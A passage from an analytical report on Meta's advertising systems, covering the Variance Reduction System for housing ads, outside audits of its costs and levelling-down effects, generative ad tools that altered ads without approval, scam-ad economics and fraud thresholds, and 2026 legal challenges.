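4. When the ad is about to enter an auction, a controller receives the direction of each gap and an embedding of the viewer, which is a list of numbers summarising that person's behaviour. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race.
5. The controller decides whether to change the bid, and the auction then runs as usual.

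The controller uses group totals to learn which viewers to bid more for. Suppose an ad is reaching too few women, and Meta raises its bid for a batch of ten viewers, seven of whom are women. The batch scores 7 − 3 = 4. The software receives only the total, so it searches for a way to score the ten embeddings that adds up to 4. After many batches, it gives higher scores to behaviour that is more common among women. Its scores are then close to a guess at each viewer's sex, though no one has labelled any viewer as a woman. They rely on the same link between behaviour and sex that lets an ad system skew delivery without knowing anyone's sex.

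Meta applies the controller's decision by multiplying the part of the ad's total that comes from the bid:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate × multiplier + ad quality score**

The Columbus firm needed to bid about $11.33 instead of $10 to win the auctions for women, so its multiplier would be about 1.13.

Meta raises bids by one fixed multiplier instead of calculating one for each auction. The multiplier is large enough to have put about 40 per cent of past housing ads at the top of their auctions. Timmaraju and colleagues also tested a fixed decrease, large enough to have put about 85 per cent of those ads at the bottom. The decrease has a much stronger effect, because an ad with a lowered bid has almost no chance of winning, while one with a raised bid still loses most of its auctions.

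The way the software combines its adjustments for sex and race may also make decreases common. One controller handles sex and another handles race, and each signals whether to raise the bid. If the signals differ, the software leaves the bid unchanged or, in the version that can also lower bids, decreases it. If an ad is reaching too few women and too few Black people, then on this description Meta would raise its bid for Black women and lower it for everyone else, including white women and Black men. Timmaraju and colleagues don't discuss this case, and Meta may have changed the rule since 2023.

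A two-week trial on Meta's live system measured how far each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 per cent. It counted only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Reduction for sex | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

Simulations had predicted larger reductions of 92 and 68 per cent for the second version. The engineers attribute the shortfall to the extra components of a live system and to a simulator that imperfectly copies real auctions. They report how each version affected variance, but not how it affected an advertiser's costs or the number of people an ad reached.

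### The targets and Meta's results

The government and Meta agreed on targets in January 2023, and the targets rose in stages during that year. The Justice Department announced that by 31 December Meta would bring variance down to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of the larger housing ads by sex, and for 81.0 per cent by estimated race. Guidehouse's report of October 2024 gives the results for May to August of that year:

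| Variance no higher than | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target. The targets for race are looser, and they let nearly one ad in five miss the 10 per cent limit.

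These results don't show how many ads would have met the limits without correction, but Meta's trial allows a rough estimate. Between May and August 2024, 6.3 per cent of ads with 300 or more impressions missed the 10 per cent limit for sex, and 16.2 per cent missed it for race. If VRS was removing 76 per cent of the misses for sex and 54 per cent of those for race, as the stronger version did in the trial, then about 73 per cent of housing ads would have met the limit for sex without it, and about 65 per cent the limit for race.

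If Meta was only raising bids from January to April 2023, the figures for those months give the same two estimates, 27 and 35 per cent. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, much of the improvement between early 2023 and 2024 came from Meta starting to lower bids for the groups that were seeing too much of an ad.

The results for race also depend on how Meta estimates it. Guidehouse tested this on invented data for about 10,000 people. Without privacy noise, 96.0 per cent of the invented ads had a variance of 10 per cent or less. Meta's noise cut that to 85.3 per cent on average, so it tends to make Meta's results look worse than they are. The labelling rule had a larger effect. Meta assigns a person to a racial group when the estimated probability is above 50 per cent. When Guidehouse raised this to 60 per cent, only 59.5 per cent of the ads stayed within the 10 per cent limit. A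 stricter rule leaves more people unlabelled, so each ad's shares probably rested on fewer impressions and varied more. Guidehouse accepted the 50 per cent rule as standard practice.

VRS could pass a test based on estimated race while ad delivery remains uneven by actual race, because the surname method's errors make skew look smaller. Checking for this requires a test that doesn't use Meta's estimates.

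### Running the same ad with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues ran such a test on Meta. They placed each ad twice, with the same picture, text, budget and kind of audience, and declared only one copy as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run one undeclared. They instead used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

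Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, with clicks as the objective. It targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. The auditors used three pairs of lists for each ad and tested sex and race separately, for a total of 36 paired experiments. As in the earlier audits, they inferred viewers' race from location, so the test did not depend on Meta's surname method.

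Without VRS, variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 experiments. With it, variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 experiments without VRS.

The auditors could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of all their VRS ads, which was 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white. This method is partly circular, since a set of ads will tend to be close to its own average. But Meta also reports roughly how many people on an uploaded list it has matched to accounts, and those figures gave an audience that was 43 per cent Black and 57 per cent white. The estimate is therefore probably close, and the gaps without VRS were too large for an error of a point or two to matter.

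When an ad is labeled as housing, Meta also removes inputs such as age and sex from its delivery models, so the experiments measured the combined effect of everything the label changes.

The ads with VRS reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02 per cent higher. Because every ad had the same $20 budget, the two figures largely reflect the same result. At that rate, the Columbus firm would have to spend about $560 instead of $500 to reach the same number of people.

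The average is more reliable than any single pair, because the two copies in a pair went to different people and may have faced different competition. But it comes from very small ads that ran for one day, and a campaign with a hundred times the budget might lose more or less. Imana and colleagues later corrected an error in their figures for men's reach and costs in the hair-product tests, and reported that their conclusions still held.

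### Job and credit ads

The settlement's targets cover only housing ads. To see whether VRS worked as well for job and credit ads, the auditors reran the hair-product ad on three audiences, declaring it as a job ad or a credit ad.

| Declared as | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for ads declared as job or credit ads stayed above 10 per cent. Meta publishes no targets for these categories, and the most likely explanation is that it allows larger gaps in them.

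This evidence covers one product and three audiences, so it is weak evidence for two categories. But it also bears on Meta's removal of age and sex from its models, which applies to job, credit and housing ads. That removal and a weaker VRS together seem to have closed only about five points of the gap. The much larger fall under the housing label must therefore come mostly from the stricter correction.

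A job ad like the Columbus firm's may therefore get much less help than a housing ad. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) promised to extend the system to job and credit ads but gave no figure for how closely those ads' viewers would have to match the audience.

### Reaching fewer people in every group

A platform can close a gap in ad delivery by showing the ad more to the worse-served group or less to the better-served group. The second approach is called levelling down if the worse-served group gains nothing. Ebadolahi points out that Meta could meet the settlement's targets this way, because the targets set no minimum for how many people an ad must reach.

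The Columbus example shows why the variance can't be used to tell the two apart. Suppose again that the best rival total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30, and that the firm has 1,000 chances to reach men and 1,000 to reach women. Men and women each make up half of the baseline.

| Meta's correction | Impressions for men | Impressions for women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
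| None | 750 | 500 | 10% |
| Multiplies bids for women by 1.33 | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Multiplies bids for men by 0.75 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The second correction produces 1,500 views of the ad and the third produces 1,000, but both get a perfect score of zero. The second costs the firm more because the firm has to beat higher rival bids. If its budget is already stretched, some of the extra money for showing the ad to women has to come from what it spends on showing the ad to men.

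In simulations published in 2024, Baumann and colleagues found that fairness rules for ad delivery can level down, making some groups worse off without helping others, unless the platform shares the cost of following the rules. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann reports similar cases in other automated decisions, where constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups much worse off.

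Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six hair-product experiments, three by race and three by sex. In four, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS than without it. In a fifth, the ad lost a large share of its viewers in one group without gaining a corresponding number in the other.

VRS can also take views away from women and Black users, as it did with the hair product ad, which went mostly to them before the correction. It would likewise reduce Black users' views of an ad for a flat or a job that Meta's software showed mostly to them, as Facebook's did with ads for taxi drivers and janitors in the 2019 audit. Whether that is good for Black users depends on whether they would want more of what the ad offers.

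Levelling down can help the disadvantaged group when people compete for a single flat or job. If fewer white house hunters see an ad for a flat, the Black house hunters who do see it have fewer rivals. But when a lender will make a loan to anyone who qualifies, or a firm needs drivers for fifty vans, each person who doesn't see the ad loses a chance and nobody else gains one.

The settlement counts impressions instead of people, which leaves a similar gap. If the Columbus firm reaches 750 men once each and 250 women three times each, impressions are equal, but three times as many men have seen the ad. Imana and colleagues want to replace the settlement's measure with one based on reach. Meta already reports reach to advertisers, so the change would need no new kind of data.

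### Leaving out the largest campaigns

The targets give an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta may leave 19 per cent of the larger housing ads outside the 10 per cent limit for race, and the terms don't stop it from choosing the ones with the most impressions.

Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, because Meta does not publish spending for housing ads. The political ads had 1.3 billion impressions in total, with a few ads accounting for most of them.

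| Ads left outside the limit | Share of impressions, if chosen at random | Share of impressions, if the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% limit) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% limit) | 39% | 90.3% |

If housing ads are as concentrated as political ads, Meta could meet its target for race while correcting only about a fifth of what people see. But housing ads may well be less concentrated, because many come from local agents with a few flats to let, while national political campaigns can spend millions on one message.

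Nothing suggests that Meta exempts its biggest customers. In Guidehouse's 2024 results, ads with over 1,000 impressions did slightly better on all four measures than the wider group that included smaller ads. This is weak evidence about large campaigns, because even the auditors' $20 ads averaged about 1,500 impressions. Guidehouse already received each ad's impressions and variance, so it could easily have reported results separately for campaigns of different sizes. Imana and colleagues recommend that future agreements set a target for each size.

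### Who pays for the correction

Meta changes the advertiser's bid and charges the advertiser for the result. It does not report the bid multiplier or the extra cost, so a letting agent whose ad reaches a tenth fewer people cannot tell why.

Meta could cover the cost itself by using the multiplier to rank the ad but not to set the price. In the Columbus auction, the multiplier would still lift the firm's total for a woman above the phone game's 0.22, but the firm would pay only what its own bid justified. Meta would give up the difference between that price and what the phone game would have paid. Imana and colleagues suggest a change like this, or a rule that VRS may not reduce an ad's impressions.

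Meta can look for a cheaper way to correct uneven delivery, but it has little reason to while advertisers pay for the correction. Advertisers can't shop around for a cheaper one, and they didn't choose who saw the ad. An argument for charging them anyway is that a firm selling homes or hiring drivers has its own legal duty not to discriminate, and complying with the law usually costs something.

Meta's public defence of VRS relies on the agreed measure, which does not cover reach or cost. In a 2023 statement, two years before the outside test, Meta called Guidehouse's first report "another step to help advance fairness and equity".

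### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tested whether the extra cost was unavoidable by comparing a $20 ad that used VRS with four $5 ads, one for each combination of race and sex. They again ran 36 experiments with the same six products. In nearly all of them, the four small ads together reached more people, so each person reached cost less. This was true for men, women, Black users and white users.

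One likely reason is that VRS raises bids by the same factor for all viewers in an underrepresented group, including those who are expensive to reach. A separate budget for women lets Meta's ordinary bidding focus on the women it can reach most cheaply.

The comparison was between splitting and VRS, so it does not show what splitting costs compared with no correction. Corpus and Koenecke tested that on Google Search with a state agency that wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. The agency was running two campaigns for its business-support website, each with a budget of about $65 a day. The goal of one was clicks on the ad, and the goal of the other was what Google calls conversions, here a second click on the site itself.

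Google labels each user male, female or unknown, and many are unknown because they aren't logged in. Earlier research suggests that people without a label are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to include them. Advertisers can't target unknown users alone, but they can target them together with one sex. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated two pairs of campaigns for six weeks in early 2025. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men plus unknown users. The second pair moved the unknown users to the women's campaign. Each sex got half the money.

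The table shows men's share of impressions among users whose sex was known. The original campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024.

| Goal | Targeting | Men's share | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Everyone (original) | 55.0% | 54.8–55.4% |
| Clicks | One sex plus unknown | 54.7% | 53.3–56.1% |
| Clicks | One sex only | 52.2% | 51.0–53.4% |
| Conversions | Everyone (original) | 48.6% | 48.0–49.1% |
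| Conversions | One sex plus unknown | 49.4% | 47.8–51.1% |
| Conversions | One sex only | 52.6% | 50.8–54.3% |

Corpus and Koenecke call the version with unknown users a useful middle ground, which is generous given these figures. In the campaign for clicks, it moved men's share by only 0.3 points, well within the range of chance, and the audience was still clearly more male than female. It did better in the campaign for conversions, but that campaign had been only 1.4 points off. Targeting one sex at a time did more to correct the clicks campaign but overcorrected the conversions campaign. The original and split campaigns also ran in different seasons, so some of these small shifts may have nothing to do with the targeting.

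The split worked much better on spending. In the campaign for clicks, men's share of the money fell from 56.3 per cent to 53.2 per cent with unknown users included, and to 49.9 per cent when the agency targeted one sex at a time. Views were still unequal under single-sex targeting because women cost more to reach than men.

Google also charged more per thousand impressions as the targeting became narrower, so the original campaigns were the cheapest and those aimed at one sex were the most expensive. Including users of unknown sex put the price between the two and narrowed the difference between men and women. Splitting the budget may therefore be cheaper than VRS, as it was on Meta, but still cost an advertiser substantially more than leaving the skew alone.

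An advertiser who wants equal views has to split the money in proportion to the price of reaching each group. At the earlier prices of $10 per 1,000 impressions for men and $20 for women, the Columbus firm would have to spend a third of its $500 on men and two-thirds on women:

| Split of $500 | Impressions for men | Impressions for women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on men | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
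| Equal money | 25,000 | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| Equal views | 16,667 | 16,667 | 33,333 |

When a firm switches from spending equally on men and women to buying equal views for each, its ad is shown a third more often to women and a third less often to men. Women gain, so this is not levelling down, but the firm gets 11 per cent fewer views overall.

Those prices change from hour to hour, so Corpus and Koenecke conclude that advertisers should keep updating the split. The agency could have done so on Google because its ads were not in a regulated category, but only Meta could do it for the Columbus firm. Meta's existing tool for moving a campaign's money between audiences sends it wherever results are cheapest. To even out who sees a job ad, Meta would have to make the tool send more money to the group that costs more to reach.

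## Do feature restrictions stop deceptive ads?

Showing a loan ad to a more balanced audience does not make the ad true. The platform's own software may add a false interest rate that an honest advertiser never gave, or a dishonest advertiser may supply one, with or without AI tools. In either case, the delivery system can make things worse by showing the ad to the people most likely to respond.

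Withholding generative ad features from lenders, landlords and drug companies prevents mistakes made by the software itself, such as Meta's tools misstating a rate in an ad. It does little to stop dishonest advertisers, and it doesn't address how platforms choose who sees an ad.

### Discounts that shops had turned off

Around the start of November 2026, the trade site PPC Land reported that Meta's ad tools could add discounts to a shop's ads without the shop's approval. Bram Van der Hallen, a digital marketing adviser, had discovered this and posted it on LinkedIn, according to *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026).

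The error came from a feature that reads the web page an ad links to and picks out discounts and promotional codes. Meta can then show these offers in the ad to the viewers it thinks will respond to them, Social Media Today reported when the feature launched. A shop can turn the feature off for a particular ad, but Van der Hallen found that a copy of that ad might still show the offers because a separate setting in Commerce Manager, Meta's tool for running a shop's catalogue, remained on. Changing that setting fixes the problem.

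The software took the discounts from the shop's own site, so a customer who clicked may well have got the advertised price, in which case only the shop lost out. The ad becomes false if the offer has expired, or if it covers only new customers or certain products and the software leaves out that condition. Hutchinson doesn't count the ads affected, so the episode is evidence that the mistake can happen, but not that it is common.

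Google is testing a similar tool with merchants in eight countries. Google promises in *Manage automated promotions* to check regularly whether each offer is still valid and to remove those that aren't. Those checks should catch an expired offer, but they may not catch a condition that the software missed at the start.

Other advertisers have complained about changes they never asked for. The bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made, because an account update had opted it into a generative feature. Exverus, an advertising agency, pulled live ads after Meta's software translated text and made new images from brands' photographs, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. Rijo describes both cases in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026), drawing on reporting by Adweek. In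 Gray's *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (2026), Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing says that Meta turns on many enhancements by default and can later add new ones to running ads.

An advertiser who checks an ad on Monday may therefore be running a different one on Friday without having asked for the change. The earlier concern about lenders publishing 80 generated texts was about texts that someone at the lender had requested.

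### The same mistake in a loan, drug or rental ad

A wrong discount in an ad for a novel costs someone a few dollars. In regulated categories, though, the law often dictates which terms an ad may state and what must appear beside them, so an AI tool can break the rules even by adding accurate information.

American credit rules let a lender advertise only terms that it offers, and any interest rate in the ad must appear as an annual percentage rate (APR), which includes most fees. If an ad for an ordinary instalment loan states the size of a payment, it must also state the repayment terms and the APR. Suppose the software copies "$99 a month" from a lender's page into an ad for a $3,000 loan but leaves out those details. That payment means an APR of about 11.6 per cent if the loan lasts three years and about 25 per cent if it lasts four, so a borrower can't tell from the ad which loan is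 on offer.

A prescription drug ad has to balance the drug's benefits with its risks. A text tool that shortens the ad might leave out the side effects, and a tool that makes the ad livelier might turn "for adults with moderate to severe psoriasis" into "clears psoriasis", which is a broader claim than the regulator approved.

Ad software could copy "first month free" into a rental ad from a page where the offer applies only to two-year leases, and a tenant might pay an application fee before finding out. Rewriting also risks discrimination, because the Fair Housing Act bans ads that indicate a preference for some kinds of tenant. If the software described a one-bedroom flat as "perfect for young professionals", families with children could reasonably conclude that they weren't welcome, even if the landlord didn't mean that.

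The advertiser is likely to be held responsible for all of these errors. The Federal Trade Commission does not need to prove intent, so a lender can break the law by running an ad that contains a sentence it never read. Meta's contract also puts the risk on the advertiser. Adweek found a new section on AI features in terms that Meta planned to introduce on 30 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, the section made businesses "solely responsible" for whatever the features create or change, including features that Meta turns on. Under the older wording, advertisers took responsibility for tools they chose to use.

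The new section is probably not in force. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta halts its Nov 20 terms* that in early November Meta put four sets of advertiser terms on hold without setting a new date and left the 2024 versions in place. Those older terms still cap Meta's liability at $100 or the advertiser's last twelve months of fees, whichever is greater, and require advertisers to cover claims that third parties bring against Meta.

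A lender has good reason to want tools that copy offers from its website turned off, and a sector restriction does this for small lenders who would never find the setting. But the restriction has to cover those tools. An outdated rate in a loan ad does more damage than an invented background, yet a rule limited to generative features, like Meta's 2023 bar, could still allow a tool that only copies existing offers.

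A narrower rule might work nearly as well. Meta could let regulated advertisers use every tool, as long as it published only the exact ads they had approved. That would have stopped the unwanted discounts and the Bookshop.org illustration, but a letting agent could still approve twenty versions at once without checking them carefully.

### Advertisers who mean to deceive

Someone selling a fake investment can make the image with another company's software, or leave the ad undeclared and hope that Meta does not notice.

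Meta also uses a label, "AI info", to address misleading AI images. In February 2025, the label covered only images and video that advertisers had created or significantly edited with Meta's own tools (Pavón, 2025, *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta’s Ads Products*). Images made with other tools, such as Photoshop or Dall-E, carried no label, so a fraudster could avoid it by using one of those.

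Meta has since narrowed that gap. In June 2026 it began looking for images from third-party tools, and it now promises on its American help page to label them. In July, however, its British page still listed ads made with third-party tools among those that would carry no label.

The label depends on the image file containing a record of its origin. Meta explained in Social Media Today's *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (2026) that it looks for signals such as C2PA, an industry standard for attaching this record. A screenshot of the image usually lacks the record, and some generators never attach one. Honest advertisers using mainstream software will therefore get labels, but a scammer can remove the record in a few seconds.

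Rijo (2026), in *Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12*, reported a scan of 37,768 ad files from Meta in which 3,379, or 9 per cent, appeared to be AI-made. Only two of those carried a disclosure. Detection software makes mistakes, but even if half of the files were flagged wrongly, the disclosure rate would be about one in 850.

Few viewers would notice a label. In 2025, Meta placed its AI label beside the word "Sponsored" when its tools had generated a realistic person. According to Meta's US page, the label now appears on a screen behind the three-dot menu, and only "sometimes" at the top of the ad as well.

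Better detection would not fix the main weakness of the labels: they describe how an image was made, not whether the offer is true. A bank ad with an AI-generated beach would carry a label even if its interest rate were accurate, while an ad with a real photograph of a flat the advertiser does not own would carry none. The labels also cover only images and video, so a false promise in the text goes unmarked whether a person or a machine wrote it.

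### How delivery finds the victims

Jeff Horwitz's November 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal Meta documents. Meta had estimated that 10.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The figure includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, so it overstates the revenue from deception alone. According to a separate estimate, Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud each day, earning about $7 billion a year.

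Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's software is designed to match ads to people's interests. Each click raises the estimated action rate for the next ad of the same kind.

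For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) collected more than 32,000 ads from 132 Facebook users over three months. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see the kinds of ads that participants found problematic, such as deceptive ads and clickbait. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22 per cent of those ads, so the researchers concluded that Facebook's delivery system had contributed to the difference. The panel was small and not all problematic ads are false, so the study is better evidence about who sees bad ads than about who loses money to them.

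In the United States, Special Ad Category rules stop advertisers from targeting declared insurance ads at people over 65, but the ad auction can still deliver the ads to them, as it probably does with pension ads.

### The 95 per cent threshold

Reuters found that Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent probability that they were committing fraud. Some threshold is necessary, because a platform that blocked everyone it slightly suspected would shut out many honest firms.

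Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, *H* the harm from letting a fraud continue and *C* the harm from blocking an honest firm. If those are the only two choices, blocking does less expected harm when

**p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + H)**

A threshold of 0.95 makes sense if blocking an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one in business. Meta's staff may never have reasoned this way, and a wrongful ban is serious for a local florist who depends on Facebook. But that ratio is hard to defend when the advertiser is offering investments to pensioners.

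Since 2024, Meta has charged suspected fraudsters who fall below its threshold for a ban more to win ad auctions, a practice its staff called "penalty bids". Stone said tests showed a drop in scam reports and a slight drop in total ad revenue after the change.

Raising the price probably protects the people who need it least. Suppose a fake debt-relief firm bids $10 per click with a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival total is 0.22. The click rates are invented, and the penalty cuts the part of the total that comes from the bid by 30 per cent:

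| Viewer | Predicted click rate | Total without penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has clicked on similar ads | 0.040 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Has not | 0.018 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The penalty stops the firm from reaching the viewer who was unlikely to click, but not the one who has clicked before. Meta would have to cut the bid's value by more than 57.5 per cent to protect that person too. The number of scam ads falls, but the remaining ones go to the people most likely to respond.

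Meta's policies left further gaps. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, and its staff concluded that only 23 per cent broke its rules. The others included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from people pretending to represent big technology companies. Although employment ads are a regulated category, the limits on them would not have affected these scams, because an ad for a fake job can be shown to all adults within 15 miles and comply with every targeting rule.

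Reuters also reported that, according to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million for the half-year. Stone said this was not a hard limit. The $135 million is about 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk.

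### The legal tests of 2026

In the United States, the main question is whether Section 230's protection for internet companies covers ads that a platform sells and delivers. In June 2026, George Russell III, a federal judge in Baltimore, ruled that it did and dismissed a lawsuit against Meta over fake real-estate ads that fraudsters had bought on Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

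Rhode Island is testing a different argument. On 22 October it became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, after a similar suit by Santa Clara County in California. According to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, published by the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, the complaint alleges that Meta helped "create, refine, and distribute" the ads. It lists design assistance, audience selection, targeting, optimisation and delivery among the services that allegedly helped fraudsters find likely victims. The state also alleges that Meta deceived the public about how hard it was fighting scams. That claim concerns Meta's own statements, so Section 230 gives Meta less protection against it.

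Rhode Island's allegations go further than the documents Reuters described. Reuters reported that personalisation led people who clicked on scam ads to see more of them, while the state alleges that Meta used its data "knowingly and intentionally" to help advertisers reach vulnerable people. A court would have to decide whether a company acts intentionally when it knows what its software does and leaves it running. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

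If Meta withheld its text and image tools, it could say that it had no part in creating deceptive ads, but it would still have chosen their audience.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, so a regulator does not have to treat Meta as the author of an ad. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to do this for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission cited millions of deceptive ads that had produced billions of impressions in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

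The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-generated or manipulated content that makes public figures appear to have profited from an investment. It also said Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and gave users poor tools to report them. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to the Associated Press, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the file and reply before the Commission decides.

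The Commission's proposed measures include verifying advertisers, training human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. Its examples included AI fakes, but it did not suggest withholding AI tools from anyone.

### Checking claims, advertisers and money

A platform could try to keep false terms out of ads by controlling the terms themselves. Since 15 November 2026, Amazon has required that prices and savings in retail ads on its store come from its own system (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon bans 'best price' claims in ads on its store*). Amazon can do this easily because it already holds the prices. Meta doesn't know a lender's rates, but it could require lenders to supply them in a fixed form, then insert the APR and repayment terms into every version of an ad. Software could rewrite the surrounding text without changing the numbers. This would guard against honest mistakes and leave a record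 of what a dishonest lender had promised.

Ad review has to catch the advertisers who lie. Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that putting more effort into review works. Ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content made up 19 per cent of Meta's revenue from China before a special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Other things also changed in that period, but the fall and rise were large, and the team achieved the fall in six months without restricting any regulated category.

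Review also needs rules that cover the fraud. Meta's reviewers could have applied the policy as written correctly to all 146 Singapore examples and still taken no action on about 112 of them.

Advertiser verification would make it harder for banned advertisers to return under a new name, and would give police someone to look for. It does not show that an ad is true, and criminals can take over a genuine advertiser's account. Reuters described a Canadian air force recruiter whose hacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scam to her friends, one of whom lost C$40,000. Those were unpaid posts, but a thief who controls a verified business account could use it to buy ads.

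Liability would reduce what Meta gains by not acting against suspected fraudsters. Its staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the riskiest scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year. The maximum European fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $9.5 billion based on the 2024 revenue implied by Reuters' figures.

Making platforms refund victims would lower the threshold more directly, because it would raise *H* for Meta in the formula above. If *H* became ten times larger, the threshold would fall from 95 per cent to about 66 per cent. Meta would then block many more fraudsters, but up to a third of the advertisers it blocked near the threshold would be honest. A small lender with a new account and an unusual offer might easily be one of them, so a platform with this liability would also need a quick way for advertisers to prove who they are and get their ads back.

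## Who checks the restrictions, and what follows a breach

Meta's limits on job, housing and loan ads apply only when Meta knows what an ad is for. Suppose the Columbus firm declares "none" when it advertises for drivers, and Meta doesn't notice. The firm can then show the ad only to men under 40 and use any AI tool that Meta withholds from employers, and Meta will not adjust the bids to even out who sees the ad. The restrictions therefore depend on how well Meta spots undeclared ads, and on whether anyone outside the company can check its work and make it correct its mistakes.

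### Finding undeclared ads

When an advertiser declares a regulated category, Meta's software blocks forbidden settings, so enforcement is almost automatic. Meta relies on human reviewers and machine learning to catch undeclared ads. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate ads, lists what Meta's software examines to detect political ads: images, video, text, targeting information and the page an ad links to. If Meta detects job ads in the same way, it should easily spot one that links to an application form, but an ad that shows a van, reads "Drive with us" and links to the firm's home page would be harder to spot.

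The penalty for a false declaration is light. In its instructions for developers, Meta warns only that it may pause the ads until the advertiser corrects the campaign, though it could also act under its general ban on discrimination.

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) depends on the same label, so a housing ad without it gets no correction unless Meta catches it.

A missed housing ad also drops out of the compliance figures, because Meta reports only the ads it has classified as housing. This probably changes the overall rate very little. In mid-2024, 83.8 per cent of reported housing ads met the 10 per cent limit for race, and by the earlier rough estimate about 65 per cent would have met it without correction. If Meta had missed one housing ad in ten, the true rate would have been about 82 per cent. But advertisers who want to exclude people have the most reason to avoid the label, and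 the overall rate is a poor guide to their ads.

### How many ads Meta misses

Most outside tests of Meta's detection concern political ads, and the most detailed ones are several years old. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million political ads and 29.6 million other ads from more than 215,000 advertisers to find out what Facebook did when an advertiser had not declared an ad as political.

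Worldwide, Facebook missed 161 undeclared political ads for every 100 ads it flagged, so it found at most 38 per cent of them. In the United States, 55 per cent of the ads it flagged were not political. Laura Edelson, one of the lead researchers, told Michigan Public (2021) that the high rate of false alarms had surprised her, and she called Facebook's methods "rudimentary". WXPR (2021) reported that more than 70,000 political ads ran during Facebook's temporary ban on them around the American elections.

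A detector can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the ads it flags when the ads it is looking for are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million undeclared ads are really job ads, and the software catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It finds 9,000 job ads and flags 19,800 others, so 69 per cent of the flagged ads are mistakes. A platform can make the software more cautious so that it wrongly flags fewer ads, but it will then miss more job ads.

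*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) measured how often platforms mistakenly blocked ads under their political rules. During the 2018 American election campaign, its researchers had people post ads about products, national parks and Veterans Day, none of which concerned the election. Facebook blocked 4.2 per cent of them. The researchers saw no sign that Google was enforcing its political rules, but they could not tell whether Google was lax or more accurate, because they did not test ads that broke the rules.

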